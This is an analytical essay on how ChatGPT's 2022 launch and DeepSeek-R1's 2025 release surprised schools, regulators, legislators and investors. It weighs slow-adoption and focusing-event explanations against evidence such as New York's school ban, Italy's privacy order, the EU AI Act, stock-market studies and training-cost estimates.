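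Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why an alarmed government may choose the wrong kind of response. It has to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies to make hospitals and power grids more resilient, whereas a president may need only an executive order to restrict a few AI companies. Restriction is faster, and it is more satisfying because it puts the burden on the companies that created the risk. The two have long favoured resilience, so they are hardly neutral, but officials under pressure do have good reason to prefer whatever they can announce soonest.

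Powerful companies may also be best placed to use a policy window. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) applied Kingdon's framework to generative AI, treating the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. They argued that the launch further concentrated power in the largest technology companies, which used their technology and political influence to reshape policy. Daniel Schiff's earlier study of how AI reached the US policy agenda, *Looking through a policy window*, found that advocates of ethics also had some success, but governments added their concerns to a traditional strategy for promoting innovation.

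A shock alone also can't determine what a government will do. Every US state learned about the new AI systems at the same time, but the states responded differently. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi attributed differences in their laws to party politics and each state's institutional capacity, both of which existed before the shock. Officials who want to use a policy window well therefore need to prepare while the public is paying little attention, and for that they need information early.

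### What each view predicts

The two challenges make different predictions about ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and the models that companies withheld in 2026.

If adoption sets the pace, ChatGPT should have caused trouble quickly where people could use it without permission, as pupils can, and slowly where employers had to reorganise. The trouble in schools should also have lasted as long as pupils kept using ChatGPT. If surprise was the main cause, schools should have recovered within months, once teachers understood what the tool could do. The focusing-event view predicts a burst of official activity after ChatGPT's launch, even though developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020. It also predicts that most lasting rules came from proposals made before the launch.

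Investors can sell shares in minutes, so markets could fall after DeepSeek-R1 even if adoption was slow. The better test is whether companies changed how they used AI, or how much computing they bought, in the following months. *AGI is not a milestone* says the model surprised analysts because they hadn't realised how quickly AI capabilities spread between countries. If so, they misjudged a rival's speed rather than what AI could do. On the focusing-event view, officials would have used the alarm to revive existing plans for competing with China, whether or not the model posed a new danger.

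For the withheld models, the slow-adoption view predicts that damage will depend mainly on how long defenders take to repair their systems. A hospital that heard about Mythos in April but installs patches twice a year should fare little better than one that heard nothing. If the focusing-event view is right, the announcement alone should have moved governments more than several years of steady improvement in AI hacking did. A company could then produce the useful part of a shock just by publishing what a model can do.

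Both views would also be weaker if institutions with early warning prepared without public alarm and fared much better than the rest. That would show that adoption was fast enough for the warning to help, and that institutions didn't need a shock to prepare.

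## ChatGPT and whether hidden capability caused the surprise

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on the web on 30 November 2022. Two months later it probably had about 100 million users, and people often cite the launch as the moment when AI took the world by surprise. Developers had already been able to buy most of the same abilities for months, which makes the launch a weaker example of abilities building up out of sight and then surprising the public.

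### What developers could already use

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to it through an API, which lets a programmer's software send text to a model and receive a reply. In January 2022 it added InstructGPT, which it had trained to follow instructions. According to its launch post for ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022), it made ChatGPT from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

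The fullest account of what changed is *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history in MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. John Schulman, a co-founder, said that the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. These recollections date from three months after the launch, but they are fairly credible because OpenAI had little to gain from playing down its most successful product.

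Outsiders could easily have missed the earlier models. A week after ChatGPT's launch, AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as an update OpenAI had not previously announced, so developers must have been using the early versions under other names. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also gave developers a GPT-3.5 model called davinci-003 in the week of the launch.

| Date | Event | Who could use the model |
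|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 | Developers |
| January 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT | Developers |
| Early 2022 | The GPT-3.5 base model finishes training | Developers, for most of the year |
| About August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes its main stage of training | Not the public |
| Late November 2022 | OpenAI releases davinci-003 | Developers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | The public, for free |
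| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The public |

### What was new in ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in almost the same way as InstructGPT, and the main change was the use of conversational data. First, people wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with InstructGPT's training examples, rewritten as dialogue. Then people ranked several possible answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scored answers, and adjusted the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

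That change mattered more than the benchmark scores suggest. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect. Schulman said that the model more readily inferred what users wanted, and that users could get it by going back and forth with the model. For example, someone who gets a letter of complaint that is too angry can reply "make it politer". Benchmarks that score a single answer to each question don't measure this. OpenAI had therefore closed a small elicitation gap in GPT-3.5.

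The chat window and the price also changed on the day of the launch, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An easy interface was probably not enough by itself. Players of AI Dungeon could already talk to GPT-3 about anything, and Fedus said he thought the odds were against ChatGPT because there had been so many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot. A low price doesn't explain why people kept coming back, either. But a free chatbot that answers in ordinary language is easy to show to other people. Schulman recalled that screenshots of ChatGPT filled his Twitter feed in the days after the launch, and anyone who saw one could try the same question within minutes.

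Leike admitted that OpenAI itself did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. "We don't know," he said.

### What remained hidden

OpenAI did have a much stronger model that the public could not use. According to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, GPT-4 finished pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text, about seven months before its release. That was around August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared.

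Google also had unreleased models. At a staff meeting in December 2022, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean reportedly said that Google's language models were just as capable as OpenAI's (TechYes, 2022). According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, two Google researchers had built a chatbot by early 2021, but executives feared for the company's reputation and search advertising.

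So at least two companies had hidden capability when the surprise came. But the launch of ChatGPT revealed neither GPT-4 nor Google's chatbot, and it left the internal-public gap almost unchanged. It mainly closed the awareness gap, since specialists already knew roughly what GPT-3.5 could do and most other people did not. This breaks the link between the first two premises of the argument for earlier exposure, because beliefs jumped in response to a model that was already on sale.

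Most people in 2022 did not use APIs for programmers, so a defender of the argument could fairly reply that releasing a model through one hardly put it in public view. But that problem would need a different remedy, because OpenAI had already released this model and a rule against keeping models inside the company would not have helped.

### How the 100 million estimate was made

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted. OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days. According to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, by the commentator Alan D. Thompson (2022), GPT-3 had taken about two years to reach a million. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, since many people had used GPT-3 through other companies' products without signing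 up with OpenAI.

The famous estimate that 100 million people used ChatGPT at some point in January 2023 came from the investment bank UBS. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), UBS based it on data from the web traffic company Similarweb, which found that about 13 million different people visited ChatGPT on an average day that month, more than twice as many as in December.

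Both numbers can be right only if the average user visited on about four days in January (13 million × 31 ÷ 100 million). If the average was six days, there were about 67 million users, and if it was three, there were about 134 million. The estimate of monthly users therefore depends heavily on how often each person visited, which daily traffic doesn't measure.

Its general size is still believable. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* reports that OpenAI's website had 18 million visits in November, 304 million in December and 667 million in January. UBS put the number of users at 57 million by the end of December. ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, noted that TikTok had needed about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years. ChatGPT's popularity also lasted, and *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and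 colleagues, calculates that around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025.

ChatGPT drew so many users that OpenAI's servers often could not cope. Those users also taught the company things it had not learned from selling the same models to developers. Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that problems the company already knew about had become critical once so many people were using the product. OpenAI had tested the model before release and found that GPT-3.5 gave the same unwanted answers. The company learned mostly about what people do with a model, which is one of the things iterative deployment is supposed to reveal.

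### Google's response

Google already knew most of what a language model could do, but it learned from ChatGPT that a competitor had a chatbot and that people wanted one badly enough to forgive its mistakes.

Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved teams from other work onto new AI products, according to a New York Times report cited in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. In an internal memo seen by CNBC, Google told the team working on LaMDA, its conversational model, to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over other projects. At the December meeting, Dean had said that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would damage its reputation more. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

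ChatGPT prompted Google to act faster than it had thought wise. Search Engine Land called Bard's debut rushed and said it significantly hurt Google's reputation. This is awkward for supporters of early release, because a launch that OpenAI presented as iterative deployment led its largest rival to give up some of its caution within ten weeks.

### Schools block ChatGPT and change their minds

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in the first week of January 2023. Klein (2023) reported in *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?* that some experts thought other districts would be making a huge mistake by doing the same. Los Angeles and several other large districts also blocked the site, according to Education Week (2023).

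On 18 May the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, Banks (2023) regretted the "knee-jerk fear" and promised teachers a toolkit and examples of good practice. The block had been milder than it sounded in the headlines, since ChatGPT was on a list of restricted sites with YouTube and Netflix, and a school could ask for access. Pupils could presumably still use it at home, where they write most of the essays that worried teachers.

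ChatGPT surprised New York's schools, but to say it overwhelmed them would be an exaggeration. The district blocked it in about five weeks, a cautious and easily reversible step, and made the more considered decision to lift the block less than five months later. This fits the prediction that schools would recover within months if surprise was the main problem. But the reversal is evidence only about the policy. Banks did not say that teachers could now tell a pupil's work from a chatbot's, and lifting the block does not help them do so.

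He also writes that when officials consulted the district's own teachers, they found that many had already started teaching about the future and ethics of AI through an existing computer science programme. This bears on early warning because the awareness gap was within the school system. Some staff knew a good deal about AI before the people who set the rules consulted them.

### Italy's temporary order

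On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy until it complied with privacy law. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to the Italian news agency AGI (*"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT*, 2023). The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response and offered to cooperate.

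The authority set out its conditions on 12 April (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, name a valid legal basis for training on it, and ask users their age. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or deleted. The deadline for most of this was 30 April, and OpenAI restored the service two days before then, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

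The order therefore led to changes within about four weeks in a product with perhaps hundreds of millions of users. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), though otherwise scathing about European enforcement, credits the Garante with the new privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check. In the formal case, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land reports that the ground was procedural. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision about the launch period by the time of the Rome ruling.

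Here too, the launch prompted an institution to act but did not overwhelm it. The Garante had a law, knew how to apply it and got most of what it asked for. Earlier news of the model's abilities would have made little difference, since the authority's objections concerned personal data and children and would have applied to a much less capable chatbot. OpenAI had been training models on web text for years, but the regulator intervened after ChatGPT became popular and leaked data. This suggests that it needed a reason to investigate more than it needed advance notice.

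### The EU AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by the risks of their intended use, so a system for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. A model that can do both tasks does not fit easily into this scheme.

The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard (2023) says this gap became clear after ChatGPT's release, and that "fortunately" the European Parliament was still debating the law and could fill it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes.

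Some policymakers had noticed the problem before ChatGPT launched. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, and the text already covered general-purpose AI (Council of the EU, 2022). ChatGPT had launched only six days earlier, far too recently for the governments to have negotiated new provisions in response. The text left the details to a later measure, which the Commission would write after studying the likely effects (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes a stricter proposal on general-purpose systems to the Czech presidency of the Council.

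ChatGPT changed the urgency and strength of the rules. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a text that, for the first time, placed duties on the makers of "foundation models", whatever the models' eventual use. Several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, resisted the Parliament's position that autumn, and general-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects in the negotiations. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that the two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch.

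European legislators were surprised by ChatGPT's popularity, according to Gstrein and colleagues, but they were well placed to act on it because they already had a bill in progress and an unfinished idea about general-purpose AI to build on. Research on focusing events would lead one to expect this. A launch in 2021 might have shaped the Commission's first draft, while by 2025 the law had passed and legislators would have had to reopen it. When the surprise came in the legislative process probably mattered more to them than a few months' warning would have.

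### What investors and entrepreneurs did

Almost nobody expected ChatGPT's success, so economists have used its launch as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that affects some groups much more than others. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) asked whether investors began to favour American companies whose employees do work that a chatbot can speed up.

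They started with 19,265 task descriptions from a database of occupations. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether a tool like ChatGPT, or software built on it, would at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. They combined the answers into a score for every occupation, and used millions of public profiles from sites like LinkedIn to work out which occupations each company employs. They could then rank the companies by exposure and calculate the return from buying shares in the most exposed fifth while betting against the least exposed fifth.

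In the two weeks after the launch, shares in the more exposed companies returned over 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the less exposed ones. Eisfeldt and colleagues put the total difference for the two weeks at 5 percent in the abstract of a revised version of the paper. By the end of March 2023 the difference had passed 9 percent. Finance and transport companies lost value overall, while publishing and computing companies gained. Exposure made no significant difference in mining or construction, where most of the work is physical.

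If investors had already understood what the models on the API could do, a chat version with similar benchmark scores should not have moved prices this much. The result suggests that the awareness gap extended to professional investors. It isn't conclusive, because an investor who knew all about GPT-3.5 could still reasonably have bought shares on learning that millions of people were willing to use ChatGPT. The 9 percent figure is also weaker evidence because the period it covers includes the release of GPT-4.

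The study contains no evidence that the launch overwhelmed the market. Share prices diverged over several weeks as investors worked out what ChatGPT meant for different companies, and on average they treated it as good news for the more exposed companies.

A second study, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), divided China into a grid and compared areas where many people had AI skills before ChatGPT's launch with areas where few did. After the launch, the areas with more skills saw a sharp rise in new small firms, which accounted for 6.0 percent of all firms founded in the country. Fewer large firms started there. The effect was strongest for first-time founders and for businesses that could use AI and needed little outside money.

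These results cover the two years to the end of 2024, so they include the effects of the many better models that followed ChatGPT. China also began to lift its zero-Covid restrictions a week after ChatGPT's launch. The reopening affected the whole country, but it could distort the comparison if places with many AI specialists recovered faster.

The response was largest where people already knew the most about AI and had the least to discover. This makes more sense if ChatGPT and its successors made existing capabilities cheaper and easier to use, and people with the right skills could take advantage of this first. It is hard to explain if the launch mattered mainly because it revealed what language models could do.

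### Whether an earlier release would have softened the surprise

If OpenAI had put a free chat window on InstructGPT in January 2022, the same reaction might have come ten months sooner. Schools would still have been in the middle of a school year, and the Garante would have had the same objections. Statements that ChatGPT's abilities were not fundamentally new support this possibility, since they imply that a product good enough to impress the public could already have been built.

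An earlier launch might also have drawn little interest. GPT-3 received plenty of press coverage in 2020 but did not lead New York to write a policy on essays. If the conversational training made as much difference as Fedus said, a chatbot without it might have held people's attention briefly and then failed, as earlier attempts had. Either way, an earlier launch would not clearly have given institutions a gentler introduction. If the chatbot had caught on, the surprise would have come sooner, and if it had not, the surprise would still have come once the product was good enough.

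Early release probably did help the public adjust to the next model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people had been using a weaker chatbot for three and a half months. If GPT-4 had been the company's first chatbot, people would have met the chat format and a much stronger model on the same day. New York would have written its first policy about the better model, and the European Parliament would have had about three months, instead of more than six, before it adopted its text. This is modest support for iterative deployment. The benefit depends on ordinary people using the earlier model, which two and a half years of GPT-3 on an API had not achieved.

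Showing people plainly what the model could do might have reduced the surprise more than releasing it earlier. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and launched it so quietly that, according to the account Willison quoted, many of its own employees did not notice. In spring 2022, OpenAI could have invited a few school districts to run their own essay questions through InstructGPT. This would have required no new model, helped no competitor, and given the people who set the rules more convincing evidence than a benchmark score. They might have ignored it, as most people ignored GPT-3, but in New York they could at least have asked the teachers who were already interested.

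## DeepSeek-R1 and the market fall of January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for AI, lost 17 percent of its market value. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company. ChatGPT had surprised people with abilities that programmers could already pay to use, and R1 was even less of a secret. DeepSeek had released a public preview in November, described the underlying model in detail in December, and published R1's weights a week before the fall.

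### Two months of public notice

DeepSeek, an arm of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, opened a preview of R1 on its website on 20 November 2024. DeepSeek (2024) said the preview matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised to publish open models soon. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, to paying users in September. DeepSeek let users read the model's reasoning as it appeared, while OpenAI showed only a summary (The Decoder, *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*).

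On 26 December DeepSeek announced V3, a general-purpose model that anyone could download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put its training cost at $5.576 million. It also disclosed that DeepSeek had improved V3's reasoning by distilling from a model in the R1 series. Readers of the report could therefore tell that the company had a reasoning model good enough to teach V3.

Specialists noticed DeepSeek-V3 at the time. Its weights appeared online a day before the announcement, and Willison wrote in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that the release looked "very significant". A programmer with early access had already tested V3 on a coding leaderboard, where it came second to o1. The Decoder reported V3's training cost and its use of R1.

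DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. DeepSeek (2025) described the model as on par with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. People could try it on the company's website, and programmers could use it through an API for $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview.

| Date | Event |
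|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview to paying users |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of R1 on its website |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek announces V3 and its training cost |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and a report on its training |
| 26 January 2025 | DeepSeek's app overtakes ChatGPT in Apple's US store |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia falls 17 percent and the Nasdaq 100 falls 3 percent |

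### Why the market took a week

US markets were closed on 20 January, then traded for four days while R1's weights, report and prices were public. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the main movement in market prices to between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January. By then, outsiders' analyses and the first adoption figures had circulated.

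Public interest built up over the same week. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that attention among machine-learning specialists was immediate and that public attention peaked a week later. In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, an early dissertation draft, Zhao (2025) found that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day of the release, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. In *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership*, a Bloomberg report from the morning of the fall, Vishnoi and Hsu (2025) said that the buzz had grown over the weekend.

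Later accounts sometimes leave out the week between R1's release and the market fall. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Nvidia's loss at about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss of value in stock market history, and calls the impact on the market "immediate". That is accurate only if the delay is measured from when the app became popular rather than from the model's release.

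Investors learned of R1 about a week after specialists did, and of the training cost about a month after. Over the final weekend, the model mainly became much more widely discussed. Investors could tell from the app's success that other investors would soon be looking at DeepSeek too, and anyone who expected others to sell had a reason to sell first. The app's success was otherwise an odd reason to sell shares in chipmakers, because a popular chatbot needs a lot of chips to run.

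### Which part was the surprise

R1's ability was probably new to most of the public, but not to the industry. Taboga judges R1 broadly equal to o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning, and OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for four months. Even by the summer of 2025, hardly any of ChatGPT's free users were using them, so R1 must have been the first reasoning model that many people who downloaded DeepSeek's app had tried.

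The app also let people watch a model reason. Two days after the market fall, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which he suspected that this was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention. He noted that showing the reasoning is an interface choice unrelated to the model's ability. The preview had shown its reasoning since November without causing a sensation, so visible reasoning can't have been enough by itself. It may have mattered more once the model was better and people were already sharing the app.

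People also worried because DeepSeek was Chinese. Vishnoi and Hsu wrote that the model raised questions about America's technological dominance. Amodei considered the falling cost of AI routine, but thought it was geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the latest drop.

Judging by share prices, investors were thinking mainly about cost. They sold shares in the companies that supply computing power, while Meta and Amazon, which buy a lot of it, rose slightly. Taboga's explanation is that if a company could train and run an excellent model for a small fraction of the usual cost, analysts had overestimated how many chips the industry would need.

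A second Chinese release helps separate the effect of R1's low cost from the effect of its Chinese origin. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models. The company planned to publish the model's weights, as DeepSeek had done with R1. But running Kimi K3 through a standard set of tests cost only 29 percent less than running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Change in price | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
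|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chipmakers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | No data | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell about as much after Kimi K3 as after R1. But in Taboga's comparison, rival Chinese developers lost the most after Kimi K3, and Nvidia lost much less. One would expect this if R1 had alarmed investors about demand for chips and Kimi K3 had alarmed them about competition between developers.

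The comparison is not a controlled test. Taboga did not try to isolate the effect of either model, and companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chipmakers for other reasons, and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again. A strong Chinese model was no longer new by then, so the comparison can't rule out that DeepSeek-R1's Chinese origin added to the alarm in January 2025.

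### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous figure of $5.576 million is the training cost of V3, not R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The H800 is a weakened version of Nvidia's H100 made for sale to China. The main stage of training, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, accounted for $5.328 million. Teaching the model to handle longer documents cost $238,000, and the final adjustments cost $10,000.

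DeepSeek said in the same passage that the total covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because of these omissions. That criticism applies to many of the headlines, but it is a little unfair to DeepSeek, which had stated the main exclusions.

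The hourly rate also understates what a company has to spend. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips for a little under two months. Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion. At that average price of $20,000 each, the cluster's chips alone would cost around $41 million. Nobody could start from nothing and build V3 with $5.6 million, but counting the full $41 million as V3's cost would also be wrong, because a company can reuse the chips for later models.

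*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, a version that reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. To make R1, the company collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. After that, it trained the model on selected examples of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

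According to a later peer-reviewed account that Taboga cites, the computing for R1's reinforcement learning cost about $294,000. Adding the cost of V3, the model R1 started from, brings the total to about $5.87 million. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of making R1 as $300,000, which leaves out V3.

V3's weights had been public since December, and extra training at about 5 percent of its original cost turned a model of that kind into R1, a rival to o1. The elicitation gap in the public model was therefore large. DeepSeek had said publicly that it was working on closing the gap, but other companies would have needed the method as well as the weights to do the same. DeepSeek published much of the method in its report on R1 in January.

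Outsiders could not audit the training run, though they could check whether the number was plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did this with standard formulas. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only the relevant parts of the network for each token. For V3, N is 37 billion. With about 13.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The paper converts its own, nearly identical estimate into 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. If every parameter had worked on every token, the same text would have needed 18 times as much computing.

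So the figure was believable, and V3 was efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of similar or lower performance that took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, even though it used better chips. People were wrong to compare the cost of one training run with the billions that American companies spend on everything they do.

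### Whether the cost was ahead of the trend

Amodei argued that V3 was about as cheap to train as anyone following the industry should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3's American competitors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were nearly a year old, so matching them should have cost a quarter to a third as much as training them had. He also thought V3 was weaker than those models, by enough to roughly halve the expected cost again. Using the quarter figure, he concluded that V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as the American models.

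Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If it cost about $45 million, eight times as much as V3, then V3 was exactly on trend. If it cost $30 million, V3 was somewhat more expensive than the trend implied. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. The older estimate excluded improvements in hardware and efficiency, and Amodei had good reason to think progress had accelerated, but his readers had to take the new rate largely on trust. He also had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor. Still, he accepted DeepSeek's reported cost, praised its engineering, and said that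 V3, the more innovative of the two models, was the one that should have drawn attention in December.

Amodei's calculation does less to explain the price of R1. DeepSeek charged about 1/27 of what OpenAI had charged for o1-preview four months earlier. His example of normal progress was a tenfold fall in price over 15 months, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He pointed out that training models to reason was so new that several companies could temporarily do it well for little money. OpenAI also had little competition for this kind of model, so part of its price was probably profit. Investors who thought reasoning models had suddenly become much cheaper to use were right, regardless of what R1 cost to train.

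### Who gained from a cheap model

Nvidia's shares could fall without investors thinking that R1 was bad for business in general. Zhao's finished 2026 dissertation looked at the companies most likely to use such a model. According to the earlier draft, Zhao counted mentions of generative AI in each American company's calls with investors in 2023 and 2024, then split the companies at the median into high-exposure and low-exposure groups. The main sample excluded AI developers and their hardware suppliers.

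Zhao then measured abnormal returns, the part of each share's price movement that the overall market and the company's size and valuation don't predict. From 21 to 28 January, companies in the high-exposure group gained 1.2 percentage points more than the others. Zhao estimated that this difference was worth about $200 billion for 733 companies, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. AI developers and hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent.

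The gain was larger among companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect. This supports Zhao's explanation, since such companies benefit most from a free model they can run on their own computers. The gain also did not reverse over the following month, as it might have if the reaction had been a brief craze. Two placebo tests, one using mentions of tariffs instead of AI and the other using the days before the release, showed no significant effect.

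Part of the 1.2 points may reflect shares that didn't fall, rather than shares that rose. Chipmakers pulled the whole market down on 27 January. Companies that talk a lot about AI often move more sharply than the market, so the method would predict a bigger drop for them and, if that drop didn't happen, count the difference as a gain.

Zhao also used two websites where investors can question Chinese listed companies to ask whether they were using DeepSeek. Of the 925 companies that replied, 23.2 percent said they had already deployed it and another 31.6 percent planned to. That is faster than people who think adoption takes many years would expect. But companies answering investors in public had a strong incentive to say yes, and "deployed" may mean only that a few employees were trying it. Companies that tell investors how they use the model mention internal management slightly more often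 than products or services.

### How quickly the alarm passed

Some people called the reaction excessive almost at once. On the day of the fall, the analyst Daniel Newman told Fortune (*DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, 2025) that he doubted companies would go from buying billions of dollars' worth of chips to needing only hundreds of chips. By the next afternoon, Confino was reporting in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (2025) that people on Wall Street believed the industry would bounce back. Nvidia, whose fall Amodei called "baffling", regained about 9 percent that day.

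By spring the episode no longer had much effect on the wider market. *Markets caught in cross-currents* (2025), from the March quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describes the late-January jitters about AI and worries over tariffs as too minor to derail investors' generally positive mood. In July Nvidia surpassed its value from before the fall to become the first company worth $4 trillion.

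Demand for chips did not drop. Taboga notes that Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. Taboga also reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to many models, grew about a hundredfold between R1's release and July 2026. The closed models of the four leading American developers lost market share there, but programmers still used them nearly 40 times as much as before.

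Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. Amodei had described the mechanism in January 2025. If a new technique halves the cost of training, a company with $100 million to spend usually still spends it all and trains a model that would previously have cost $200 million, because a better model is worth so much more to it.

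The recovery does not prove that selling was foolish. Nvidia's later revenue came partly from the rise of AI agents, which use far more computing than chatbots, and investors could not be sure in January how fast the use of agents would grow. Newman and Amodei were right about demand, but they did not know then that spending would nearly double in a year. The stronger reason to call the fall an overreaction is that the cost figure was old, covered only one training run, and was close to what at least some specialists expected.

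### What governments did

Officials responded within days, mostly with concerns that predated R1. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day of the market fall. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data ten days after R1's release, whereas it had taken four months to act against ChatGPT. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on 4 February, and in mid-February South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended until DeepSeek complied with local law.

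These orders were about an app that sends its users' data to China. They would have made as much sense for a much weaker chatbot. They also did little to restrict the model's weights, since a company in Rome could still legally download R1 and run it on its own computers without sending anything to DeepSeek.

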